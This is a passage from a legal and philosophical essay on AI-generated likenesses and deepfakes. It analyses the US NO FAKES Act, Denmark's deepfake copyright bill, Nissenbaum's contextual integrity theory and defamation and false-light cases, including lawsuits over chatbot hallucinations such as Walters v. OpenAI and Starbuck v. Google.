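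A plaintiff who can prove larger losses recovers those instead, plus the defendant's profits from the replica. The court can add punitive damages for malice, and a winning plaintiff recovers her legal fees. A label stating that AI made the replica is not a defence.

There are exclusions for news, documentary, commentary, satire and parody, and for fleeting or negligible uses, but they do not apply to replicas that depict sexually explicit conduct. Federal law defines that term in terms of sexual acts and lascivious display of the genitals, so an ordinary bikini picture would usually fall outside it, and a stranger who posted one could still claim the exclusion for satire or parody.

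The bill also covers products and services that are primarily designed to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", have little other commercial use, or are marketed for that purpose. A model adapted to generate one particular actress fits this description easily, but a nudification tool fits it poorly because it is designed to undress anyone in a photograph rather than a particular person. The bill does not make the makers of general image generators liable simply because users can produce replicas with them.

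The bill would count as an intellectual property law under section 230, which would end the appeals courts' disagreement for claims brought under it. It would displace some state publicity claims, but not state laws on digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025, such as the ELVIS Act.

### Denmark's bill

Denmark has tried to give everyone a similar right through its Copyright Act. In June 2025, the Danish Ministry of Culture published a cross-party agreement that proposed two protections. One would protect the whole population from having realistic digital imitations of their appearance, voice and other personal characteristics shared without their consent. The other would protect performing artists against imitations of their performances. The ministry wanted to give everyone a clear legal basis for having such material removed.

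The main rule in the first draft was a new section 73a. According to a summary on the legal commentary site Mondaq, it prohibited making realistic digital imitations of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. It covered imitations made by any digital method, with or without AI, so it also applied to the skilled retoucher who poses a problem for Kirkpatrick's theory. It protected foreigners as well as Danes, until 50 years after the year of their death. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* describes the sanctions as removal and civil damages, with no criminal penalty.

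Section 73a depended on consent, which the person could presumably give in return for payment. It is less obvious whether she could also transfer the whole protection to somebody else, as an author can assign the economic rights in a book. The section's place in the Copyright Act doesn't settle this, because the Act also contains authors' rights to credit and respect for their work, which stay largely with the author. The trade press has trouble classifying the measure too. World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* (2026) uses "personality rights" in its headline and "automatic IP rights" in the sentence below.

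The Danish parliament's culture committee raised a related objection in *Spørgsmål 26*, a written question to the minister. It cited the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, who had called the Danish plan the right idea in the wrong legal framework. Copyright exists to encourage people to share creative work in exchange for payment, and the committee asked how that fitted a law meant to stop people from sharing fakes.

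The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported a more practical concern, that the new right would duplicate existing ones. Danish criminal law already covers identity theft and some sexual material, and marketing law covers unauthorised commercial use of a person's picture. But none of these laws clearly covers a realistic, non-sexual, non-commercial fake of an ordinary person, so section 73a would add the most protection there.

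The timetable has slipped repeatedly. An early draft was to take effect on 31 March 2026 and a later one on 1 July. Denmark notified its draft to the European Commission, and IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission sent comments on 3 February. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on 8 October and told the Ritzau news agency that she hoped it would take effect at the new year.

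Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the bill permits satire, parody and political or social criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others. Stampe's own experience shows how awkward this exception is. In B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), she describes how someone used a picture from her profile to make a video in which she appeared to speak. She found this deeply intrusive and said a satire notice at the end would not change her view. Yet her bill leaves the courts to decide whether such a clip is real satire or uses satire as an excuse.

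### Whether people should be able to sell the right

People who can sell the rights to their likeness can lose control of it. A young singer who assigns her likeness in a first record contract, as Tennessee allows, may find ten years later that someone else decides how her face is used in advertisements. The American bill reduces this danger by banning assignment during a person's life and limiting licences to ten years. But a licensee can acquire the power to authorise uses by others, so for up to a decade someone else may decide who can use the person's likeness. Replicas made under a licence can also stay in use after it expires, on the terms originally agreed. After ten years, a studio could not make new scenes with an actor's replica, but it could keep showing the old ones.

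If, as Kirkpatrick holds, the wrong lies in making a decision that belongs to the person, then granting a licence is normally a way for her to exercise her authority, and forbidding it would also be disrespectful. A broad licence signed under pressure is harder to defend on these grounds. The requirement for a "reasonably specific" description of the intended uses helps because the parties must state what the person is agreeing to, but the phrase leaves much to the discretion of whoever drafts the contract.

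Another objection is that ownership mainly benefits the famous. Actors, musicians and their heirs have licences to sell, and the American bill's provisions on renewal after death, record labels and collective bargaining matter little to anyone else. One exception openly favours the famous. A defendant is not liable for a replica whose resemblance to a real person is "purely coincidental", but only if that person lacks public recognition or their likeness lacks commercial value. There is therefore no liability to a stranger whose face a model happens to generate, though there might be to a film star. The exception would not defeat the claim in the bikini reply, because the woman supplied her actual photograph.

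A property right in a likeness also applies whether or not the image deceives anyone. This helps the victim of an obvious fake, but it means that a licensed use does not infringe the right, however deceptive it is. If an actor licenses a replica to recommend an investment he has never heard of, viewers are just as deceived as by an unauthorised version, but the property right gives them no claim. An heir could similarly license a dead politician's replica to endorse a party the politician opposed. Advertising or election laws may forbid such uses, but for reasons unrelated to who owns the likeness.

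Goodyear replies that publicity law grew out of Warren and Brandeis's concern for dignity, not out of merchandising. He argues that deepfakes injure dignity through loss of control, damaged reputation, and ostracism and shame. He proposes that courts stop requiring commercial use and weigh the harm and any benefit to free expression, as publicity law already does to some extent. He cites several earlier scholars, including Jennifer Rothman, who wanted to restore the right's concern with dignity, and admits that they had little success.

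His proposal treats the same right as protecting both economic value and dignity. A claim gets past section 230 only if the right is intellectual property, a label that took hold as courts came to emphasise economic value. But the right must also protect dignity if it is to cover a sexualised fake that nobody sells. One right can do both, as copyright does in many countries by protecting an author's income and her personal connection to the work. Still, a judge who accepts the economic argument has little reason to accept the dignity argument, and defendants will point out the tension. Legislation avoids this problem because a legislature can protect people who have nothing to sell and still call the right property.

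### An unknown woman and an actor

California and Tennessee law offer different remedies to the woman in the bikini reply and an actor shown in a fake investment advertisement. In California, the actor has an almost ideal claim, because the advertiser knowingly used his likeness to sell something and his usual endorsement fee shows what he lost. The woman has no obvious claim under section 3344 and might have to pay the other side's legal costs if she sued and lost. In Tennessee, both can seek an injunction, but only the actor is likely to recover much money.

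The NO FAKES Act would narrow the gap considerably. The woman could notify X, have the image and its exact copies removed, and ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify the person who posted it. If she won in court, he would owe her at least $5,000 and her legal fees. The fixed sum matters more to her than to the actor, who would usually claim his actual losses and a share of the advertiser's profits. But a harasser might avoid paying by deleting the picture, because an individual who promptly takes a replica down on learning of the violation can escape liability.

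She would also risk a penalty for false statements in her notice, a risk the actor can leave to his agents. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a notice owes at least $25,000, five times the minimum award against the individual who posted the image. Failing to consider in good faith whether an exclusion applies counts as a knowing misrepresentation, so a woman without a lawyer would have to think about satire and commentary before asking X to take down a picture of herself in a bikini. An honest mistake should not cost her anything, but the warning could discourage her from sending the notice.

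Denmark's approach would treat the two most equally. Both could demand removal on the same ground, and the actor would have extra protection only if someone imitated his performances.

None of these laws would help the colleague in the private nude, since the man who made it published nothing and sold nothing.

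## Privacy as contextual integrity

The friend's edit is hard to excuse under image rights laws because the sender never asked permission. The most natural excuse is that members of a group chat expect such jokes from one another. Contextual integrity is a theory of these expectations. Nobody can sue for a breach of it, but lawyers and computer scientists often use it to explain why a particular use of personal information is wrong.

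In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) tried to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. American law then divided information into private and public, and once someone had revealed a fact about herself to a third party, companies could do almost anything with it. Nissenbaum argued that every part of life has rules about information. She drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who had argued that different spheres of life have their own principles for distributing goods. She considered surveillance unjust when it ignores the rules of the sphere it intrudes on. Her 2010 book *Privacy in Context* developed this idea into a full theory.

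### The five parameters of a flow

In this theory a context is an area of social life, such as healthcare, education or friendship, with its own roles, activities and purposes. A patient who phones her doctor from a supermarket is still taking part in healthcare, because a context is not a place. Each context has norms about how personal information may pass between people. Many of these norms are unwritten. For example, friends are expected not to repeat what they hear about each other's marriages, and people rarely ask colleagues what they earn.

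Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, where "flow" means only that information passes from one party to another. A full description of a flow has five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a holiday photograph;
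- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes.

Consent is one of many transmission principles, along with confidence, reciprocity, sale and legal compulsion. A tax office can demand to know what someone earns without violating her privacy, because the norms of taxation permit it. A company does not make a flow of information appropriate merely by getting users to click "I agree". Permission is much more central to Kirkpatrick's authority view.

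The parameters also explain how people can lose privacy in public. People on a street can see the passers-by who see them, but they cannot see who watches a street camera's recording, so the camera removes reciprocity. Nissenbaum similarly argues that ten people who each glimpse the contents of a shopping cart on ten occasions differ from one company that records and stores all of them. By the same reasoning, the woman in the bikini reply did not give up every claim over her photograph by posting it on a public account.

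### From a breach to a verdict

An analyst who uses the theory identifies the context, describes the flow and compares it with the context's norms. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider list three possible results in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*. If the flow conforms to the norms, the analysis ends. If it departs from one, there may be a prima facie breach, meaning a breach unless further reasons justify it. If no norm covers the flow, they call the gap a lacuna. Both a prima facie breach and a lacuna require further evaluation.

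The analyst then considers who gains and who loses, including any shift in power, and how the practice affects moral and political values such as autonomy, fairness and democracy. Finally, she considers how it affects the purposes of the context. This last step is the most distinctive part of the theory. Nissenbaum's main example is medical confidentiality. Employers would gain from seeing applicants' health records and patients would lose, and people could argue for a long time about whose interests matter more. But patients who fear disclosure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's and so undermines the purpose of healthcare. The same reasoning can justify telling public health officials about a patient's infectious disease against her wishes.

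Nissenbaum favors established norms by default because she presumes they reflect a compromise between many interests. A new practice can still override an old norm if it does better on these three counts. In the 2010 book, the analyst compared the new practice with the older one it disrupted. By 2019 Nissenbaum had concluded that many digital practices have no useful predecessor and that an analyst can evaluate them directly. This change helps in evaluating image-editing tools, because strangers had no earlier custom of replying to a photograph with an instant altered copy.

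### The formal version

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, translated parts of the theory into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what has already happened and what must happen later. Nissenbaum was one of the four authors. They divided norms into positive ones, which permit a flow, and negative ones, which restrict it. In simplified symbols, every message in a context has to satisfy this rule:

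send(p, r, m) ∧ contains(m, q, t) → (P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pⱼ) ∧ (N₁ ∧ … ∧ Nₖ)

The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". If person p sends recipient r a message m containing information of type t about subject q, at least one positive norm P and every negative norm N must hold.

A positive norm holds only if the people have the roles it names, the information is of the type it names, and its condition is met. A negative norm requires its condition to be met only when the roles and type match. It therefore holds automatically for any other type of information, so requiring every negative norm to hold does not block unrelated messages.

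*Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, illustrates the rule with HIPAA, the US law on health information. One clause, a positive norm, permits healthcare organisations to disclose health information for treatment. Another, a negative norm, requires the patient's authorisation, with some exceptions, before anyone uses or discloses psychotherapy notes. If a therapist sends her notes to a patient's surgeon to help with treatment, the message satisfies the positive norm, but without the patient's authorisation it violates the negative one, so the rule forbids it.

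The logic can also express conditions about the past and the future. A bank may have to give customers a chance to opt out before it shares their data, and a hospital that could not ask an unconscious patient must give her the choice once it can. Other conditions are harder to formalise. Software can check who sent a file and when, but a person may have to judge whether it was sent for treatment, and would have to judge whether an altered picture was meant as a joke.

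The formal rule is stricter about new kinds of messages than Nissenbaum's own procedure. It forbids any message that no positive norm covers, whereas Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider would treat such a message as revealing a gap in the norms and evaluate it. A programmer who used the formal rule for an image editor would have to block every kind of edit that no norm permits, including harmless ones.

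### The bikini reply and the friend's edit

Nissenbaum developed the theory before people could edit a stranger's photograph by typing a sentence, and the application to the test cases here is not hers. The bikini reply involves three flows:

| Parameter | The woman's post | The stranger's request | The chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman | The stranger | The company running the chatbot, at the stranger's request |
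| Recipient | People who read her account | The company running the chatbot | Everyone who reads the thread |
| Type of information | A clothed photograph | The same photograph, with an instruction to change it | Her real face on an invented, barely clothed body |
| Transmission principle | She chose to publish it | Without her consent | Without her consent |

The original post and the reply have the same subject and may have largely the same readers, but the type of information and the transmission principle change. Norms about public photographs generally let strangers look at them, comment on them and perhaps share them, but it is hard to think of an accepted norm that lets strangers sexualise them. Nissenbaum observes that people commonly react to a breach with surprise, shame or anger, as did the woman who told a Grok user "I didn't give you my permission". The reply is therefore a prima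 facie breach of contextual integrity.

The evaluation also goes against the stranger. He gains some amusement and X gains some activity, while the woman suffers public humiliation. The burden is unequal too, since Fontana and colleagues found that most targets of such requests were feminine-presenting. As for the purpose of the context, people post pictures of themselves to talk to others and present themselves as they wish. If anyone could answer a photograph with a sexualised copy, many women would have reason to stop posting, just as patients who lack confidentiality have reason to stop confiding in their doctors.

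In the friend's edit, the recipients already know the woman in the photograph, the picture is harmless, and the friends expect such things to stay in the group. If the group regularly trades jokes of this kind, the message conforms to its norms and there is no violation of contextual integrity. A court can reach this conclusion without pretending that she consented to the hat. The conclusion changes if the sender forwards the picture to her employer, because the recipient is different, or if he keeps sending pictures of her in hats after she has asked him to stop.

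*Cheng v. Sun*, the Beijing case about the WeChat group for photographers, shows how the parameters work together. Suppose the group had three norms, in the form that Barth and colleagues use: members may send one another playful pictures of a member, nobody may send a sexual picture of a member without that member's agreement, and nobody may send altered pictures to a member who has objected to them. Sun's first picture, with the exposed chest, violated the norm against sexual pictures. The later ones violated the norm against sending altered pictures after an objection, even those that were merely strange. Contextual integrity thus explains why both the sexual content and the objection matter, whereas on Kirkpatrick's view the sexual content affects only the consequences of the wrong.

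### Invented bodies

Contextual integrity is seriously difficult to apply to the chatbot's reply because of the type of information it contains. Someone who reads a leaked medical record learns a diagnosis, but people who see the generated nude learn nothing true about the woman's body, because the model invented it. Nissenbaum (2007) described contextual integrity as an account of the transfer of personal information, not as a full definition of privacy. A defender could therefore accept that a generated nude is wrong for some other reason. The theory would then contribute little on the most common complaint about image editors, so it is worth trying to bring such images within it.

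A defender of contextual integrity can start with the original photograph, which does contain true information about the woman. She shared it with readers of her account, and the stranger passed it to a company to make a sexual picture. In the private nude case, the man similarly sends his colleague's photograph to the operator of a nudification app, a recipient she would never have chosen. Data protection law, the area of law closest to the theory, supports a similar complaint, and the two women in the Beijing template cases won on that ground.

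But if the man runs the software on his own laptop, he sends the photograph to nobody. His colleague's complaint would then disappear, but it should not depend on whose computer he used. X could make a related argument, since it already held the photographs that users asked Grok to edit. Nissenbaum's emphasis on roles partly answers this argument, because a company that hosts a woman's pictures has a different role from one that makes sexual images of her, but it does not resolve the case of the man using his own laptop.

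Treating the upload as the breach also fails to separate serious wrongs from trivial ones. Someone who uses an online editor to brighten a friend's holiday photograph sends a company the same kind of information about the same person, also without asking. The two users differ in what they want done with the picture.

Nissenbaum has considered adding a sixth parameter, for use, at the urging of Anupam Datta, one of her co-authors on the formal version. Datta had pointed out that US health and finance rules often refer to how organisations use data, and Nissenbaum wrote that she was "increasingly persuaded" that the addition might be necessary. She was concerned about corporate takeovers, through which a company can obtain data that it could not have requested directly. The formal model that Datta and colleagues describe already covers uses as well as transmissions. A use parameter would also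 cover the man with the laptop, who received his colleague's photograph properly but used it improperly, and would distinguish editing it to undress her from brightening the sky. But the theory would then no longer concern only flows, and analysts would need norms about what people may do in private with pictures they already have.

A different defence treats the generated image as new information about its subject. Nissenbaum describes a food chain for data, in which analysts derive "higher-order" information from simpler information. The American retailer Target, for example, worked out from purchases which customers were pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that an analyst must evaluate such an inference separately, because the norms about groceries do not automatically govern information about a pregnancy. She rejects the assumption, which companies often make, that they may use the inference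 as they like if they obtained the purchase records properly.

An editing model also produces a more intimate image from an ordinary photograph. Nissenbaum even counts invented categories as information. Data brokers created the label "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people of low net worth in the countryside, and she sees no sharp line between it and a familiar label such as heart disease, because companies treat people differently on the basis of both. The comparison with generated images holds when viewers might think the image is genuine. A false report that a customer is pregnant can embarrass her as much as a true one, and an unlabelled nude can look like a leak.

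The parallel is much weaker for the bikini reply. A data broker uses "rural everlasting" to describe real people, but nobody in the thread thinks the picture describes the woman's body. A defender could say that the relevant type of information is "a sexualised depiction of her", whether or not anyone believes it, but then rude drawings and comic novels about real people would also count as flows of personal information, and the word "information" would exclude very little.

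The legal scholar Lisa Austin made a broader version of this objection in 2003, arguing that many norms about the misuse of information are more precisely described as norms against harassment or defamation. A man who shouts a sexual remark at a woman in the street breaks a norm of public life, but he discloses nothing about her. The bikini reply is at least as similar to his remark as it is to a leaked file.

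### Contextual confidence

Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023), in *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, extend contextual integrity to cover authenticity as well as privacy. They define the context of a communication as who is communicating, and why, where, when and how. People have contextual confidence when they can identify a communication's authentic context and protect the communication from "reuse and recombination" outside its intended context. They regard the two abilities as interdependent, since people cannot set rules to protect a setting they cannot recognise.

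They also argue that disinformation may breach contextual integrity, because many settings have a norm of truthfulness. Truthfulness here means saying only what one believes, so a newspaper that honestly publishes an error and later corrects it has not broken the norm. This argument fits the fake endorsement well, because the advertiser conceals who is speaking and why, which deprives viewers of the context they need to judge the recommendation. Nissenbaum's five parameters describe this wrong less directly, since the victims include the viewers as well as the person depicted.

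Viewers of the bikini reply know what they are looking at, so they can still identify the context. The woman has lost only the ability to protect her photograph. The word "recombination" is useful here because it applies whether or not the result reveals anything true. A man who uploads a picture to an undressing app has clearly recombined it, even if he never shows anyone the result.

Contextual confidence does not provide a test for individual pictures. Jain and colleagues present it as an ideal for a whole system of communication, one in which breaches of contextual integrity are unlikely. To decide whether a particular edit is a breach, an analyst still needs a norm that forbids it. If "intended context" meant whatever the subject intended, a politician could object to any unwelcome quotation. The paper's examples suggest that norms decide the matter instead. Someone who talks to a journalist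 can expect to see her words in print unless she has said that they are off the record, whatever she privately hoped.

A parameter for use seems to me the most promising of these repairs. It covers the private nude on a laptop without condemning the sunny sky, and we don't have to pretend that a known fake conveys facts. But it depends heavily on settled norms about altering pictures, which may not exist.

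### Who sets the norms

The formal version was easiest to apply to hospitals and banks, where statutes define roles and duties. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) points out that social networks have no well-defined contexts or roles, and that their users follow implicit norms. Friends, customers and thousands of strangers may all read the same woman's public account, and each group may have different ideas about what is acceptable.

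Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, thinks that companies would exploit this uncertainty if courts adopted the theory as a legal rule. He imagines a neutral judge deciding between a company and someone who says it violated her privacy. Nissenbaum compares search engine users to researchers in a library, which implies strict confidentiality. Google could reply that they are customers of a commercial service, or an audience for its advertisers, and the judge would have to choose. If the judge then turned to the wider evaluation, she would find an unranked list of values that includes autonomy, democracy, efficiency, security and freedom of speech.

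X could use the same tactic. Its lawyers might call the image editor a new form of expression and argue that, by posting her photograph in a public thread, the woman placed it in a context where people remix whatever others post. Diamantis also worries that a company's victories last longer than an individual's. A company that loses can change its product slightly and try again. If it wins, the practice may become normal, and later judges would treat it as part of the context.

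*Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) discusses a principle the Obama White House proposed in 2012, that companies should handle personal data consistently with the context in which people provided it. Technology firms welcomed the proposal, and Nissenbaum suspected that they understood "context" as their own platform, industry or business model. On those readings, a company that changed its product would also change what its users were entitled to expect. She insists that a context is a social domain. In her 2010 book she had already denied that social networking sites create a new context with rules of their own. When friends talk on a platform, the norms of friendship still apply.

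This reply works against X in the bikini case. The woman may have posted the photograph for friends, customers or the general public, but none of these settings has a norm that lets strangers digitally undress her, so the judge need not decide which one applies. The reply is less useful when the plausible contexts have conflicting norms. A joke that is acceptable in political debate may be cruel among colleagues, and a clip on X can reach both audiences.

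The norms of a social domain are also not always decent. Suppose that the boys in a school class regularly exchange undressed pictures of the girls, and everyone in their group chat considers this normal. An analyst who took the group chat as the context would find no breach. She could choose the school as the context instead, but that choice would reflect a judgment she had already made about the boys. Nissenbaum acknowledges that established practices may simply be those that suit the powerful. She hopes that evaluating interests, values and purposes can expose what she calls "the tyranny of convention". Here it surely would, because the practice harms the girls.

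That makes the argument depend mostly on the evaluation. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) reports that studies of how people use technology mostly identify appropriate flows and rarely evaluate them. Such studies can show that people dislike a practice, but if enough users come to accept it, the same method will record it as appropriate. If X had left Grok's image editing unrestricted for years, the feature's defenders could have cited millions of replies as evidence of a norm. Nissenbaum could answer that a practice is not legitimate just because it is common, but a judge would then have to explain what is wrong with the pictures without relying on custom.

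## Defamation and false light

Each victim of a false accusation on X could still sue for defamation even if such accusations became common there, because custom is no defence to a damaging lie. A judge in a defamation case also does not have to decide which context a photograph came from. Diamantis thinks companies would exploit that choice.

### The case for using defamation law

Nearly every legal system already has some form of defamation law, so victims need not wait for new legislation. In August 2026 a court in Chandigarh ordered Meta to remove an AI-made video of Sukhpal Singh Khaira, a member of the Punjab legislature, within 72 hours. According to the OECD's *Court Orders Meta to Remove Defamatory AI-Generated Video of Punjab MLA* (2026), the video put his features on a fabricated body, and the court considered it defamatory. The court was able to act even though India has no general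 statute on image rights.

Defamation law targets lies, which few people defend. The hairdresser's customer and the friend who adds a silly hat have told no lie about anyone, so they aren't liable for defamation. A nude fake made by hand is the same falsehood as one made with an app, so the technique doesn't matter. This result is hard to reach under Kirkpatrick's theory.

Courts have also had a long time to work out how much speech to protect from defamation claims. Truth is a defence, opinions and parodies usually escape liability, and by 1835 English judges were reading an accusation together with any correction published alongside it. Nobody yet knows how courts would apply the satire exceptions in the Danish and American bills.

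### What a claimant has to prove

Viewers must be able to recognise the claimant. Under English law's strict rule for text, a writer can be liable to someone he never meant to describe. But *Pornographic Deep Fakes* (Keren-Paz, 2025) recounts *O'Shea v MGN*, in which a High Court judge refused to apply that rule to a pornographic advertisement whose model happened to look like the claimant. Someone whose face an AI model generates by accident would therefore have a weak claim in England. The people in the test cases don't face this problem, because the user chose them.

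At least one person other than the claimant must also see the image and be able to take it as a statement of fact. In Georgia, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), people must reasonably be able to take the statement as describing "actual facts" about the claimant or real events he took part in. The supposed fact must be false and make people think less of the claimant.

In England, section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 requires claimants to prove that a publication has caused serious harm to their reputation or is likely to. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that judges must consider the statement's actual effect on its readers as well as the meaning of its words. Many US states instead presume damage when the accusation is grave enough, a category called libel per se.

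Finally, the publisher must usually be at fault. In the United States, private individuals generally have to show that the publisher was at least careless. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials, and later public figures, have had to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Spite is not required. The rule defeats many claims against newspapers, but it does little for someone who orders a fake, because he knows the event never happened. It mainly protects people who share a fake believing it is real, and companies whose software produced it.

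### Kiesau v. Bantz

Crystal Kiesau was the first woman to serve as a deputy sheriff in Buchanan County, Iowa. In 1999 she let a police-dog training school put a photograph of her and her dog on its website. In February 2001 Tracey Bantz, another deputy, copied the picture on his home computer and altered it so that she seemed to have pulled up her uniform shirt to expose her breasts. For about ten months he showed it to people and emailed it to others, including local police officers, at first under his own name and later anonymously. An assistant police chief who received one of the anonymous emails traced it to him.

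A jury awarded Kiesau $96,000 in compensation and $60,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld both awards. In *Kiesau v. Bantz*, Justice Wiggins (2004) rejected Bantz's argument that the picture only expressed a low opinion of her, because it conveyed a precise claim that anyone could check by asking Kiesau, and Bantz had sent it to colleagues without a disclaimer and outside any political debate. Kiesau did not have to prove actual malice, because a low-ranking deputy was not a public official and appearing on the dog school's website did not make her a public figure. The ruling on the website should also help the woman in the bikini reply, since she only posted a photograph.

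Once the jurors found the picture libellous in itself, the law presumed that it had damaged Kiesau's reputation. Yet the $96,000 she recovered was all for emotional distress and medical costs. A psychologist had diagnosed her with an adjustment disorder with anxiety and depressed mood. Her defamation claim thus compensated her for humiliation, which is probably what most victims of such images want.

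The ruling is less secure on whether viewers could have believed the picture. Bantz said it was a parody, and the justices agreed that it would be one if nobody could reasonably take it as fact. But the trial judge had asked the jurors whether people would understand the picture to "attack a person's integrity or moral character". Colleagues who knew that Bantz disliked Kiesau could have recognised the attack even if they knew the picture was fake. The justices treated the two questions as equivalent, and Wiggins mentions no viewer who believed the picture. *Kiesau* is therefore good authority against a convincing fake presented without explanation, but weaker authority against an obvious one.

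### Charleston v News Group Newspapers

The British tabloid *News of the World* printed pictures of two near-naked models who seemed to be having sex, with the faces of Anne Charleston and Ian Smith on the models' bodies. The two actors played Madge and Harold Bishop in the Australian soap opera *Neighbours*, and the headline was "Strewth! What's Harold up to with our Madge?" The pictures came from a pornographic computer game whose makers had used the actors' faces without asking them. The article explained this and condemned the makers.

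The actors conceded that the article as a whole did not defame them. They argued that some readers look only at headlines and photographs, and that those readers would have thought worse of them. The House of Lords dismissed the claim in March 1995. Lord Bridge held that a publication has a single meaning in libel law, the one it would convey to an ordinary, reasonable and fair-minded reader (Tan, 1995, *Libel cannot be based on just the headlines*). Neither side could call witnesses to say how they had understood it. Someone who read only the headlines was not that reasonable reader, and a court had to consider the headlines and photographs ("the bane") together with the text that corrected them ("the antidote").

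A correction does not always cancel a defamatory meaning. Lord Nicholls, quoted in the case summary *Charleston and Another v News Group Newspapers Ltd and Another*, warned that newspapers with defamatory headlines "are playing with fire". Ordinary readers might miss a correction far down the article, especially on a continuation page. Still, the barristers' chambers 5RB concludes in *Charleston & Smith v News Group Newspapers Ltd* that a defamation claim is unlikely to succeed if the article, headline or caption makes clear that the image is altered.

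In the bikini reply, the antidote is the stranger's request, which everyone can read directly above the picture. If another user reposts the picture elsewhere without the request, viewers see the bane without the antidote. That user has published a new statement with a different meaning, and the woman may have a claim against him that she lacks against the stranger.

Keren-Paz doubts that *Charleston* should settle today's cases. The Lords decided it before the Human Rights Act 1998 strengthened privacy in English law, and nobody asked them whether publishing the pictures was wrongful on other grounds. The newspaper also portrayed the actors as victims, whereas most people who make sexual fakes intend to degrade the person shown. These are good reasons to allow a different claim, but a labelled fake is still not a false statement.

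### False light

False light is a US privacy tort that some states recognise alongside defamation. Under the Iowa version, which Wiggins quotes, the defendant must give publicity to something that puts the claimant in a false light, the false light must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and the defendant must know of the falsehood or recklessly disregard it. The claimant need not show damage to her reputation, so even a flattering falsehood can qualify. But publicity generally means reaching the public or a large group, so showing a picture to one colleague would not normally be enough.

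False light suits the humiliation in a case like Kiesau's better than defamation does. Keren-Paz cites the American scholar Melville Nimmer, who argued in 1968 that a woman would be as humiliated by a picture of her face on somebody else's nude body as by a real nude photograph. Kiesau also sued for false light and won, but the Supreme Court of Iowa did not review that verdict because the same picture and distress already supported her defamation award.

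This overlap is the main reason some states reject false light. In *Cain v. Hearst* (1994), the Supreme Court of Texas held that the tort largely duplicates defamation but lacks many of the limits that courts and legislatures have placed on defamation to protect speech. A claimant could avoid those limits by relabelling a defamation claim as false light. In *Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1998), Minnesota's highest court accepted three other privacy torts but refused false light for similar reasons. Florida's highest court rejected it in 2008.

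Even in jurisdictions that recognise it, false light offers little protection against a known fake, because viewers who know the image is fabricated do not come to believe anything false about the person. Keren-Paz describes what seems to be the first American civil suit over an intimate fake, which a 14-year-old brought after a classmate made and shared one. Her lawyers pleaded other privacy torts and statutory claims, but not defamation or false light.

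### When software produces the falsehood

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied with a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled from the foundation. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

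*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains why the court ruled for OpenAI. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because he had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and the court refused to treat releasing a fallible model as negligence in itself, since no developer could then operate one. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice and could not, and he admitted that he had suffered no loss.

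The decision depends heavily on Riehl being an unusually well-informed reader. Lord Bridge would have asked what an imaginary ordinary reader understood, whereas the Georgia court asked about a user with Riehl's experience. Goldman also points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, no lawsuit of this kind can succeed. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects Walters would have struggled in England too, because one reader who disbelieves an accusation is poor evidence of serious harm. But she thinks disclaimers may become less effective as people come to trust chatbots more.

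In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction over Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, which had falsely associated two publishers with scams. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that the court regarded the summaries as Google's "own statements" because none of the linked pages made that connection. The court also rejected the argument that users could check the sources. Google has said it will appeal.

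In July 2026, a Delaware court let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation suit against Google that lists 22 false outputs, including accusations of rape and of taking part in the attack on the US Capitol. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, found that Starbuck had alleged enough to suggest that other people had seen them. His evidence includes the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) adds that his allegation of deliberate bias also came from the chatbot, and that the judge would not rule out the theory so early. A chatbot's account of its own audience or programming is very weak evidence, but Delaware requires only a conceivable claim at this stage. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output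 can be defamatory, so the ruling does not settle that question.

Starbuck's stronger point may be his claim that he has complained to Google since December 2023. Walters never asked for a correction, which also ruled out punitive damages, according to the ABA Journal. A company that keeps generating the same falsehood after several warnings will find it harder to deny knowing it was false.

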